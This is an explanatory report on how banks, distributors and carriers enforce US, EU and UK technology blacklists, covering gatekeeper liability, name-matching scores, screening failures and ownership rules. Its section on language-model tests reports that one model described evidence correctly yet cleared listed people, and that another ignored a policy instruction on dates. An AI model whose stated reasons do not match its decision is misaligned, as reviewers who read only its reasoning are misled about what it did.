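# How private firms enforce technology blacklists: screening, due diligence and overcompliance

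## How a blacklist depends on private firms

A technology blacklist is a public list of firms and people whom a government wants to cut off from certain goods, services or money. Governments use such lists to keep advanced equipment away from foreign weapons programmes, armed forces and, more recently, some AI developers. Private companies make most of the refusals, because they sell the chips, move the payments and fly the cargo. They have to recognise a listed party and turn it away. Legal scholars call such a firm a gatekeeper because its refusal can stop a transaction and the law makes it responsible for refusing.

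The two most important lists are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, keeps the Entity List. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDN List. Companies usually check both with the same software, but the lists have quite different legal effects.

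### What a listing does in law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have widened since then. To add a foreign party today, BIS needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

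According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), anyone who wants to send a listed party an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations must first apply for a licence if the party's entry covers that item. Some entries cover every item under those regulations, while others cover only certain categories. The requirement applies whether the listed party is the buyer, the forwarding agent, the final recipient or the user. The most common policy for reviewing applications is a presumption of denial.

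Many dealings with a firm on the Entity List remain legal. An American company may buy from the firm, and a bank may make a wire transfer for it if the payment has no connection to an unlawful export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats any dealing with a listed party as a red flag, a fact that should make a company enquire further before it goes ahead. A listing does not automatically cover separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to extend listings to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

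The SDN List restricts property and dealings, usually under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict transactions in property that foreigners have an interest in. Once the Treasury names someone, any property of theirs that is in the United States or held by a US person is blocked, which means the holder may not pay it out, transfer it or otherwise deal in it. The statute and the orders under it refer to property, but Verdier notes in *Sanctions Overcompliance* that officials and practitioners read them as prohibiting virtually all transactions with the person named. So an American company may buy office chairs from a firm on the Entity List but not from one on the SDN List, and if it holds a deposit for a firm on the SDN List, it has to freeze the money. Some parties are on both lists, and permission from the Treasury to deal with them does not replace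 the export licence from Commerce.

### Whom the rules bind, and what they must know

US sanctions apply mainly according to who is acting, and bind US persons, including the foreign branches of American companies, and anyone inside the United States. US export controls apply according to the item, and cover its first shipment out of the country, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer between two companies in the same foreign city. A distributor with no American owners or staff can therefore break US export law by selling a controlled server to another company in the same city.

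Sanctions can still apply to foreigners, because the emergency powers act also makes it unlawful to "cause a violation". Foreign banks' dollar payments normally pass through a correspondent bank in the United States. Some foreign banks removed the names of sanctioned parties or countries from their payment messages. US authorities argued that the senders had caused the American bank to break the law, and many of the senders paid large fines.

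Prohibitions differ in what a firm must know to be liable. Under strict liability, a firm can be liable even if it did not know about the violation. Verdier describes a case in which the Commerce Department fined Federal Express for aiding export violations by delivering controlled items to prohibited destinations. The company answered that it carried millions of packages a day and did not know what was in them. In 2022 a federal appeals court accepted the department's reading of the statute, under which ignorance was no defence. OFAC can likewise impose civil penalties without showing that a firm knew whom it was dealing with. Good screening may reduce the fine, but the firm is still in violation.

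Other prohibitions apply only to a firm with "knowledge". A bank that finances an item breaks the export regulations if it knows that someone has exported the item illegally or is about to. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and they allow officials to infer that awareness from a deliberate avoidance of the facts. Without such a definition, a firm would do best to learn as little as possible about its customers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this "head-in-the-sand" approach among the ways gatekeepers escape their duties. Red flags serve the same purpose as the definition, because a seller that has noticed one can no longer easily plead ignorance.

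A wilful violation of the emergency powers act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Both that act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also allow civil fines of a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can take away a company's right to export or receive American goods, which may be worse for a chip distributor than the fine. If a foreign firm has no assets in the United States, the government can still put it on a blacklist.

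### Why the law makes a third party liable

The theory behind relying on private firms comes from *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), a law article about accountants, lawyers and other professionals whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers, and asked when it is worth imposing.

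The economic case for relying on private firms starts from deterrence. A rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Raising fines costs the state almost nothing, so in principle it could set enormous fines and employ few investigators. Huang explains in a University of Chicago dissertation that this fails mainly because many offenders cannot pay. A shell company with $10,000 can lose only $10,000, whether the fine is a million dollars or a billion. The state then has to catch more offenders, which is expensive, and a firm that already deals with them can often spot the misconduct earlier and for less money. This reasoning fits blacklists well because the buyer is abroad, may exist only on paper and has little to fear from an American court, while the distributor has assets, a reputation and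 a supply contract to protect.

Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. The misconduct must be serious and beyond the reach of practicable penalties. Gatekeepers must lack enough private reason to stop it. They must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go. And legal rules must be able to get them to detect it at reasonable cost. (Huang reads the second condition almost the other way round, as a requirement that the gatekeeper already have an incentive. The two readings are compatible if the incentive exists but is too weak.)

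A technology blacklist meets the first two conditions fairly easily, since the buyer is hard to punish and the seller earns money from the sale. The other two are harder to meet. A refusal prevents little if the buyer can place the same order with a less careful competitor, and whether a firm can detect misconduct at reasonable cost depends on the information available to it. Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower, more expensive or impossible.

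He also distinguished several roles, all of which the firms that enforce blacklists play at different times. A bouncer turns people away on a simple test, as a company does when it screens names against a list. A chaperone knows the client through a long relationship and watches what the client does, which is close to the due diligence regulators now expect. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities.

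### One order and four gatekeepers

Suppose that Firm A, which runs data centres in Malaysia, orders 1,000 AI servers with eight advanced chips in each. Firm A is not on any list and has no American parent. It may plan to rent the machines to banks and universities in the region. But its purchase order would look the same if a Chinese AI developer on the Entity List had arranged the purchase, was paying for it through a holding company, and planned either to use the servers remotely or to have them trucked away after delivery.

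**The distributor** sees the buyer's name and address, the size of the order, the delivery site and whatever Firm A has written about its plans. It can compare the names with the lists and ask for ownership records, customer contracts or proof that the site has enough electricity for 1,000 servers. It does not see who controls the shareholders on the company register, or where the servers will be in six months. It can refuse the sale, which makes it the strongest gatekeeper of the four, as long as no other seller fills the order.

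Since 19 November 2026 the distributor has also needed a licence for this order, even though it involves no listed party. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. There is an exception for companies that have an American headquarters or ultimate parent, if the exporter meets reporting terms. Officials will therefore review the order before it ships, but the distributor will have collected much of their information from Firm A.

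**The bank** that handles Firm A's payment sees the payer, the payee, the amount and perhaps a line of reference text. If it lends the money for the purchase, it also has the invoice and the contract. It does not see the servers, and an ordinary transfer shows little about what the money buys. The bank can refuse the payment, the loan or the account. If the holding company is on the SDN List, an American bank in the payment chain must block the funds. If the holding company is on the Entity List instead, the bank may process the transfer unless it knows of a connection to an illegal export.

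**The freight forwarder**, which arranges transport, sees crates, a declared description and value, a route and the recipient's name. It does not normally open the crates, and it cannot see the payments or who Firm A's customers are. It can refuse to carry the goods or hold them at a port, and it is the last company in the chain that can physically stop them from arriving. The Federal Express ruling also made clear that a forwarder can be fined for an honest mistake.

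**The cloud provider**, here Firm A, has a role once the servers are running. It sees its tenants' account names, their payments and how much computing they use, but not necessarily who is behind a reseller or what a tenant is training. Unlike the others, it can refuse service at any time by closing an account. In the dishonest version, Firm A is itself evading the blacklist it is supposed to help enforce.

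A list that controls the movement of items does not easily cover remote tenants, because they never receive a server. The November 2026 rule addresses this by controlling chips according to who will use them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 of Firm A's 1,000 servers, reach the threshold. The control also applies if Firm A starts with permitted tenants and later switches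 to restricted ones. Because it depends on where a tenant's headquarters are, it covers many companies that no list names.

None of the four has all the information. The distributor knows about the goods, the bank knows about the payments, and only Firm A knows the tenants. Tuch lists such gaps among the recognised flaws of gatekeeper liability, along with the gatekeeper's financial dependence on the client it is supposed to police. He suggests encouraging the gatekeepers on a transaction to share what they know. Competition between gatekeepers causes another problem. Huang points out that when one bank tightens its checks, some wrongdoers move to its rivals, which then tighten theirs, until all of them spend more on checks than is useful to society.

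### Refusing too much and too little

Overcompliance means refusing business because of rules that actually allow it. Undercompliance means doing business that the rules forbid, or failing to make the enquiries they require. De-risking means dropping whole classes of customers or countries instead of judging each case.

Verdier distinguishes three ways a firm can go further than sanctions law requires, all of which could affect Firm A. A firm may refuse more kinds of dealing than the law prohibits. A bank might, for example, close the account of an Entity List company that only wanted to pay its rent. A firm may also refuse someone who is not a target, as when the distributor drops the honest Firm A because one of its directors used to work for a listed company. Or it may apply rules that do not bind it, as when a Malaysian bank with no American business follows the SDN List.

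In practice the line is hard to draw. If the distributor turns down the honest Firm A after a reasonable review of ambiguous documents, it loses a lawful sale, but it would have made the same decision about the dishonest one. Verdier quotes the legal scholar Emmanuel Breen, who regards prudence as an inherent part of any compliance programme. Firms often refuse the sale when they are in doubt. A distributor that stops selling to Malaysian data centres altogether no longer needs to tell the two versions of Firm A apart, and the honest one has to get its servers elsewhere.

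## Matching names against the lists

Screening software compares the name of each customer, payee or recipient with every name on the lists a firm follows. A name may be spelled differently in the firm's records and on a list even when nobody is hiding anything, so the software has to find near matches as well as exact ones, and a person has to check them. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from banks, although distributors and carriers use similar software.

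### From the list to a decision

In February 2023 Bank of Scotland opened an account for a man under UK sanctions, who identified himself with his own British passport. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the British counterpart of OFAC, later fined the bank £160,000. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the name on the passport differed from the one on the sanctions list. It had one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, no middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. CeFPro Connect, a trade news site, named the customer as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov.

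A firm starts by downloading the current lists, and it must update them quickly after every change. Within 24 hours of the UK listing one Russian individual, companies that this person owned moved about £4.3 million through Citibank's London branch, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 2, 2026* (2026), a blog post on a later fine against the bank.

The next step is normalisation, which puts names into a standard form. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) changed all text to lower case, removed punctuation and replaced common abbreviations, so that "ltd" became "limited". They used 17 such replacements for company names and 37 for addresses. Normalisation can add errors, since "St" may stand for "street" or "saint".

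Names in other scripts also have to be transliterated into Latin letters, and there is often more than one accepted way to do it. The same Russian forename can appear as Dmitry, Dmitriy or Dmitrii. OFSI noted that the letter changes in the Bank of Scotland case were common equivalents. Software can match these variants if it has a table of equivalent letters or a list that already includes them. The bank's sanctions screening had neither for the name in that case.

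A bank with a million customers and a list of 3,000 names would need three billion comparisons to check every customer against every name. Screening systems avoid most of these by first searching for plausible matches, a step that computer scientists call blocking. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenSanctions, a company that merges sanctions lists, uses blocking to find duplicate entries. Its software indexes short runs of letters from each name, along with passport, tax and phone numbers, then compares only records that share some of these. If blocking misses a true match, the two records are never compared, so nobody reviews them.

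The software then gives each remaining pair a similarity score. The simplest measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. OFSI did not print the two spellings, but "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" and "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov" differ in the way it describes. Three edits lead from the first to the second:

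1. Change the "y" in "Dmitry" to "i".
2. Add a second "i".
3. Change the "y" in "Ovsyannikov" to "i".

The longer version has 19 characters, including the space. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity is therefore

100 × (1 − 3/19) ≈ 84.

If the list entry also includes the middle name Vladimirovich, the distance rises to 14 edits over 32 characters and the score falls to 56.

Other measures handle some of these differences better. Jaro-Winkler counts the characters two names share and how many of them are out of order, and gives extra weight to the beginning of the name. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Ovsyannikov Dmitry" matches "Dmitry Ovsyannikov". Token set separates the words that both names contain from the rest, so an extra word lowers the score less. Token set would not have helped much here, because neither the forename nor the surname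 is spelled the same in both names. OFAC's search tool combines edit distance and Jaro-Winkler with a comparison by sound.

The choice of measure can affect whether a screening system flags a listed name. Citibank's London branch had a customer record for "PAO Sovcomflot", while the UK list had "Sovcomflot". PAO is the Russian abbreviation for a public joint-stock company. Plain edit distance gives this pair a score of 71, and token set gives it 100. According to Mr. Sanctions, the bank's system treated the pair as a poor match and raised no alert. The branch then processed 328 transactions worth about £5.4 million for companies that Sovcomflot owned or controlled.

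A pair of names that scores at or above a threshold triggers an alert. "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov" would trigger one against "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" at a threshold of 80 but not at 85.

A person then reviews the alert. At a typical bank, a level-1 analyst compares the customer with the full list entry and clears the alert if the date of birth conflicts or the name is clearly different. The analyst sends anything doubtful to a level-2 investigator. If the match is real, the firm blocks the funds, refuses the shipment or applies for a licence, depending on the list.

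Human review can fail even after the software flags a customer. Bank of Scotland also screened for politically exposed persons, people whose public office makes them a corruption risk, using a commercial list that included the spelling of the customer's name in his passport. An alert appeared the day after the account opened, but nobody began reviewing it until 20 February. The reviewer found that the customer had been under both UK and EU sanctions but wrongly concluded that both had ended, when only the EU had removed him. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it on 24 February.

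### Thresholds and base rates

A looser matching threshold misses fewer listed parties but raises more false alerts. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 20 of whom are listed, and its system flags 95% of the listed customers and 1% of the rest. It would raise 19 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, and miss one listed customer. About one alert in 530 would be real.

The reason is the base rate, the share of customers who are listed. The 1% error rate applies to 999,980 people, while the 95% applies to only 20. The table uses invented rates to show what might happen if the bank moved the threshold.

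| Threshold | True matches caught | Others flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Listed customers missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower | 99% | 5% | about 20 | about 50,000 | about 0 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 19 | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Higher | 80% | 0.1% | 16 | about 1,000 | 4 |

Alert rates in a real bank can be at least as high. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, fined the online bank Starling in 2024. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling found a fault in its system and screened all 3.5 million of its customers again. This produced about 48,000 alerts, or 1.4 per hundred customers. Starling also checked nearly 4 million past payments, including international transfers, which carry a higher risk, and got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments.

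Such numbers make crude refusal tempting. Suppose that half of the 10,000 false alerts concern customers from one country, who make up 2% of the million, because their names are common or have many spellings. If the bank dropped all 20,000 of them, it would halve its review work and might lose a few listed customers too. Nearly everyone it turned away would be innocent. Strict liability makes the bank pay for a listed customer whom it fails to recognise, but sanctions law does not fine it for refusing the other 20,000. (Review costs are only one of several motives for overcompliance.)

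### Tests of language models

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but risks more misses. A better way of comparing names could reduce false alerts without that risk. Large language models are the obvious candidate, because they have learned that "Int'l" means "International" and that streets with similar names may be in different parts of a city. In public tests they have removed most false alerts, but the evidence on missed parties is less reassuring.

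Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each one with an identical copy, a different entry chosen at random, a variant that should match and a close variant that should not. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the close variants, and Allen and Hatfield reviewed them. They then compared eight models from four other families with the usual methods, at thresholds from 80 to 95.

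The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and found 11% more true matches than the best older method with normalised text. The older methods scored the two kinds of close variant similarly, so raising the threshold removed many true matches along with the false ones. The models mostly gave scores near 0 or 100, and their results hardly changed with the threshold.

The language models' main drawback was that they were slow. The larger ones took about 180 seconds on average for 400 comparisons, while the older methods took about 7 milliseconds. At those speeds, one machine working in sequence would need about 15 hours to do the three billion comparisons above with the older methods, and over 40 years with a language model. Allen and Hatfield also tried a cascade that accepted exact matches immediately, used a conventional score to settle pairs that scored below 45 or above 98, and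 sent only the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% without losing accuracy.

The test was easier than live screening in several ways. It compared prepared pairs rather than searching a full list. Half of the pairs were true matches, whereas almost none of the pairs a bank compares are. It left out personal names, and all the entries came from ten Western countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet. The labels are also questionable. "Mellat Insurance Company" and "Mellot Insurance Corp." counted as different organisations because GPT-4o had written the second as a non-match. A change of one letter might be a typing error or an attempt at evasion, so a bank that cleared the pair on the name alone could be wrong.

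Smith and colleagues' dataset of real records, released in March 2026, contains 755,540 pairs of entries from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. About 77% of the pairs are true matches. OpenSanctions analysts judged two thirds of the pairs while merging the lists. The other third was derived automatically from those judgments and contains only true matches, which raises every method's score.

A matching name is not enough to identify someone on a list. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men named Khalid Mehmood. They share a country and sanctions programme but have different fathers and national identity numbers. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

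That matcher found 99.4% of the true matches in its test sample but wrongly matched about 62% of the non-matching pairs. GPT-4o found 99.1% and wrongly matched about 4%. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, small enough for a bank to run itself, came close to GPT-4o. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.5 made even fewer false matches but missed about 8% of the true ones. The language models' errors mostly came from names in different scripts and from treating small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart, as proof that two people were different.

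These results are for merging lists and may not hold for customer records. The high share of true matches in the dataset also makes the models look more precise than they would be in a bank. If GPT-4o kept the same error rates on the million-customer example, it would leave about 390 of the 10,000 false alerts along with the 19 true ones. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to review, but only about one in 20 would be real. The dataset also cannot show how many true matches blocking had already removed. Some of the public records may also have been in the models' training data.

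OpenSanctions has started to explore language models in its own work while keeping people involved. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a setup in which one model judges whether two list entries are duplicates and another looks for reasons to distrust that judgment. If the models disagree, a person reviews the pair.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, November 2026), by an employee of a Turkish bank, is the most realistic of the three tests, at least for individuals. Huyut registered the hypotheses and methods before running the main test, and included the search stage that the other two tests leave out. The test screened 12,200 synthetic customers against 7,103 entries for individuals from the UK and EU lists. Of these customers, 1,200 were listed people under various spellings, and the rest included people who shared a listed person's name or had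 a similar one.

An ordinary token-set comparison with a threshold of 85 found every listed person who used an exact name or a recorded alias. It found only 69% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, and 90.5% of those whose Cyrillic names did. A second search, which used numerical representations of names to find similar ones, raised these figures to 74% and 96%.

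Three models that a bank could run on its own computers then reviewed the alerts. A written policy allowed them to clear a customer only if the date of birth or the name clearly conflicted with the list entry. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that escalated every alert it could not clear by date of birth. For every 1,000 customers screened, the rule sent 24.4 innocent people to level 2, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9.

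The models also cleared some listed people. Under the registered test, a model counted as safe if its miss rate was unlikely to exceed the rule's by more than 2 percentage points. All three passed. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed some listed customers, which should have been impossible. The program that generated the customers had given 21 of them dates that conflicted with the list. The rule had cleared them, as the policy required, but the test counted them as misses and credited the models for escalating some of them against the policy. Without those 21 customers, the rule missed nobody, the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%, and none of the models passed.

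Each model had its own weakness. DeepSeek's treated small date differences as conflicts, despite a policy instruction not to. Google's Gemma often classified spelling or word-order variants as different names. Alibaba's Qwen usually described the evidence correctly but cleared the person anyway, so someone who read only its reasons would not have noticed the error. Huyut suggests using a fixed rule for dates, using the model only to compare names, and having people check a sample of the alerts it clears. The study did not test that combination.

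The first search missed more listed people than the review did. The token-set search missed 83 of the 1,200, and the models then wrongly cleared between 17 and 24 of the 1,097 whom the search had found and whose dates were correct. The customers, their spellings and the mix of names were artificial, so the rates may not hold in a real bank. The study covered no companies, and the models ran with their reasoning turned off.

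### What supervisors found in real firms

Since 2022 the FCA has tested firms with a tool that sends prepared names through their screening systems. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) covers its assessments of over 90 firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies. Most firms could show that their software allowed for variations in spelling. Some systems were so sensitive that false positives overloaded the staff, and others missed listed people after minor changes to a name. Some systems raised no alert for certain names on the UK list, and some firms could not justify the omissions.

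The FCA also found firms that had bought their screening from a supplier and did not know how it was set up or when the lists were updated. Many had large backlogs of alerts. The regulator did not say how common the failures were, and it chose some firms because of specific intelligence, so they may not be typical.

By 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had assessed over 150 firms. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) names weak screening and poor handling of alerts as the most common causes of the suspected breaches that firms reported. Some causes were basic, such as outdated lists and poor customer data. When an outside screening system went down at one retail bank, thousands of payments queued without screening because the bank had no proper backup. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that in the FCA's tests some firms' systems raised no alert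 for one-word names, names with digits in them or names longer than a character limit. The last two are a particular problem when firms screen companies, whose names are often long or contain numbers.

The 2026 review also found that 95% of firms that repeatedly screened their customers had no true matches among them since 2022. For payments, the figure was 98%. Many of these firms probably have no listed customers, but a firm with a broken screening system would also report no matches, possibly for years.

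In July 2017, Starling Bank set up its customer screening with an error that limited the comparison to listed people with UK citizenship or residence. By January 2023, the system was checking customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list. It had raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months before the bank discovered the fault, and Starling had no regular reports on alert numbers that might have made someone ask why. The bank also had no record of ever testing the settings, although its customer numbers had grown from about 43,000 to 3.6 million. At least one listed person had opened an account.

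The FCA fined Starling £28.96 million, partly for a separate failure in which the bank opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to take any more of them. Starling used to screen customers only after they had opened an account, and then every 14 days. It now screens them every day.

A large international bank can have similar trouble. In August 2026, OFSI fined Citibank's London branch £4.73 million over 970 payments worth about £19.7 million. The missed match on Sovcomflot was one of several causes. In 165 of the payments, the message identified a listed bank only by its bank identification code, and Citibank had not yet added those codes to its screening lists. Another 19 went to listed banks because a payment program took their names from an internal routing list that nobody had screened. Some alerts appeared on time but then waited for weeks in a backlog at the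 third level of review.

Penalty cases do not show how often screening fails, because they cover only discovered breaches. They do show that screening depends heavily on the data that reaches the matching software. Better similarity scoring would probably have caught "PAO Sovcomflot", but it would not have helped with the routing list, which was not screened.

### Chinese company names and addresses

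Many companies on technology blacklists are Chinese, but the tests provide little evidence about them. Allen and Hatfield chose countries whose names they could check themselves. They warn that normalisation is less reliable for names transliterated from Chinese, Russian, Arabic or Farsi, the most common original languages on OFAC's lists. In the dataset from Smith and colleagues, only 0.4% of entries have a main name in Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Many more Chinese companies may be listed under English names, but the published results do not include separate figures for them.

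A mainland Chinese company's legal name usually consists of a place, a trade name, a line of business and a legal form. The trade name is often just two or three Chinese characters long, and the other parts are much the same for thousands of companies. Two invented firms, Shenzhen Huaxin Technology Co Ltd and Shenzhen Lianda Technology Co Ltd, differ only in their trade names. Turning one full name into the other takes five edits out of 33 characters, which gives a similarity score of 85, slightly higher than the score for the two spellings of Dmitry Ovsyannikov. Comparing the trade names alone gives a score of 17.

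Comparing only the trade names creates a different problem. Business documents usually omit the tone marks from pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, so many different characters end up with the same spelling. The names 华信, 华芯 and 华鑫 all become "Huaxin", so even an exact match in English may point to the wrong company. "Huaxing", which is one letter longer, could be a typing error or a separate firm.

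The same company can also have several English names, because it normally chooses the English version itself, and a table of equivalent letters cannot cover them all. It may transliterate its trade name or translate it, so 东方 can appear as "Dongfang", "Oriental" or "Eastern". Its line of business might be "Technology", "Sci-Tech" or "Science and Technology". A Hong Kong affiliate may use Cantonese spelling, such as "Wah" for "Hua", and traditional instead of simplified characters.

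The original Chinese characters remove much of the confusion. The 18-character code in China's company register removes nearly all of it when both the customer record and the list entry include the code, but often they do not. Half of the entries in the OpenSanctions dataset have five or fewer fields filled in, and only 13.8% have an alias. A distributor in Malaysia may have only an English name on a purchase order.

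Addresses are of limited help in matching. A Chinese address starts with the province or city and ends with the room, while an English version usually reverses the order. "Lu" and "Road" mean the same thing, and a street name may include a direction and a number that translators put in different places. A different building or room number barely affects the similarity score but may mean a different company. Small firms also share addresses, particularly when a company-services agent registers many of them at its own office. A customer at a listed party's address therefore deserves further enquiry, but the address alone does not prove a connection.

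If a listed developer sets up a new company with an unrelated name and a new address, name matching will find nothing, however good the software is. The distributor would have to find out who owns the new company.

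## Finding out who owns a customer

A company on the Entity List can register a new subsidiary in a few days. Under the rules in force in December 2026, a seller may usually treat that subsidiary like any other foreign customer, even if it knows who the parent is. The Wire China reported, based on corporate data, that the telecoms company Huawei had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025.

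BIS applies a "legally distinct" test, which it described in the Federal Register (2025), to decide whether a company's listing also covers its branches and subsidiaries. A branch in the same country is covered because it and its parent are one legal person. A subsidiary with its own legal personality is not, and neither is a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia. The seller still needs a licence if it knows the goods will go on to the listed parent, but it can rarely check. BIS used to respond by adding subsidiaries to the list one by one, and the parents could then register more. Matt Axelrod, who once ran export enforcement at BIS, called this frustrating in remarks that Kharon (2025), a company that sells ownership data, published.

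### OFAC's 50 percent rule

OFAC closed the same gap in financial sanctions with its 50 percent rule. A company counts as blocked if one or more blocked persons own a total of at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed.

Suppose two people on the SDN List own 30% and 25% of Firm A, the Malaysian data-centre company that wants 1,000 AI servers. Neither owns half, but OFAC adds their shares together and gets 55%, so an American bank would have to block Firm A's payment. OFAC combines the shares even if the two owners don't know each other or were listed for different reasons.

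Indirect ownership works less intuitively. Suppose instead that one listed person owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of Firm A. The obvious calculation is to multiply the shares:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30.

On that measure the listed person has a 30% interest in Firm A and the rule does not apply. OFAC goes through the chain one company at a time:

1. The listed person owns 60% of the holding company, which is at least half, so OFAC treats the whole holding company as blocked.
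2. The blocked holding company owns 50% of Firm A, which is again at least half, so OFAC treats Firm A as blocked too.

For a larger group, a compliance officer can start with the listed parties, add every company in which they together directly own at least 50%, treat those companies as listed, and repeat until no more companies qualify. A company at the end of a long chain can therefore be treated as listed even if the listed person has a very small financial interest in it. If a listed person owns exactly 50% of the first of four companies, and each company owns exactly 50% of the next, the person's interest in the fourth is only 6.25%, but OFAC still treats that company as blocked.

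The step-by-step test can also be more lenient than multiplication. A listed person might own 49% of a holding company that owns 98% of Firm A, and hold the other 2% of Firm A directly. Multiplying the indirect stakes and adding the direct one gives 50.02%. But OFAC counts only the direct 2%, because the person owns less than 50% of the holding company.

To apply the rule, a firm needs to know every link in the ownership chain, with accurate percentages wherever a share is close to half. The percentages must also be recent, because a listed owner can drop below the threshold by selling a few shares, sometimes to a relative who holds them on the owner's behalf.

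### When control matters too

OFAC's rule covers ownership only. If a listed person runs a company but owns none of it, OFAC does not treat the company as blocked, although an American supplier could not sign a contract with that person. European governments also consider who controls the company. This catches more evasion, but control is much harder for a private firm to judge.

Guidance from the Council of the EU (2024) sets the ownership threshold at 50% or more, with the shares of different listed owners added together. It also lists signs of control, such as the right to appoint most of the board, the right to use the company's assets, or dominant influence exercised through a front company. Any one of these is enough to establish control unless someone can show otherwise.

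Several banks froze the money of EM System, a Lithuanian company, because a Belarusian under EU sanctions owned 50% of it. According to Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2026 that a 50% shareholding creates a presumption of control, but that the company must have a chance to rebut it.

The British ownership threshold is more than 50%, so a holding of exactly half does not meet it. According to its *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs*, OFSI does not normally add up the shares of separate listed owners unless they act jointly or one controls the other's rights. The control test, however, is very broad. It is met if it is reasonable to expect that a listed person could, if they chose to, get the company to follow their wishes in most cases or in significant respects.

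HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) describes a company whose founder, after being listed by the government, transfers all the shares to three associates and resigns as director. The public filings name only the associates, and nothing suggests that the founder still gives orders. But an earlier private deed lets the founder replace most of the directors at any time. The founder could take control by sending a letter, so the company remains subject to the asset freeze.

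A bank that has only the public filings would miss the deed, and it could still be penalised under strict liability. The Treasury suspects that this has led firms to drop customers they cannot assess. Its call for evidence drew 42 responses (O'Kane, *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control*, 2026), and respondents complained that assessments were costly and based on limited information. In August 2026 the government was still considering whether to set the threshold at "50% or more" and whether to add shares together, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

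The three systems can give different answers about the same customer:

| Listed parties' stake in Firm A | US (OFAC) | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate owners with 30% and 25% | Blocked | Presumed owned | Not owned, but perhaps controlled |
| One owner with exactly 50% | Blocked | Presumed owned | Not owned, but perhaps controlled |
| No shares, but the right to appoint most of the board | Not blocked | Presumed controlled | Frozen |

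### The Affiliates Rule

BIS issued its own 50 percent rule, the Affiliates Rule, on 29 September 2025. It extended the Entity List, and a separate list of military end users, to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least half, with the same methods for adding up shares and handling chains of ownership. If the owners' listings carry different terms, the strictest apply. In one of BIS's examples, a listed company under a presumption of denial owns 35% of a firm, and another that gets case-by-case review owns 15%. The firm faces the presumption of denial, and would even if the percentages were reversed.

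The rule made sellers liable whether or not they knew who owned a customer, and BIS wrote that they had an "affirmative duty" to find out. BIS acknowledged that the government's combined screening list would no longer contain every company that needed a licence, but it thought the change manageable because exporters should already have been doing the same work for OFAC.

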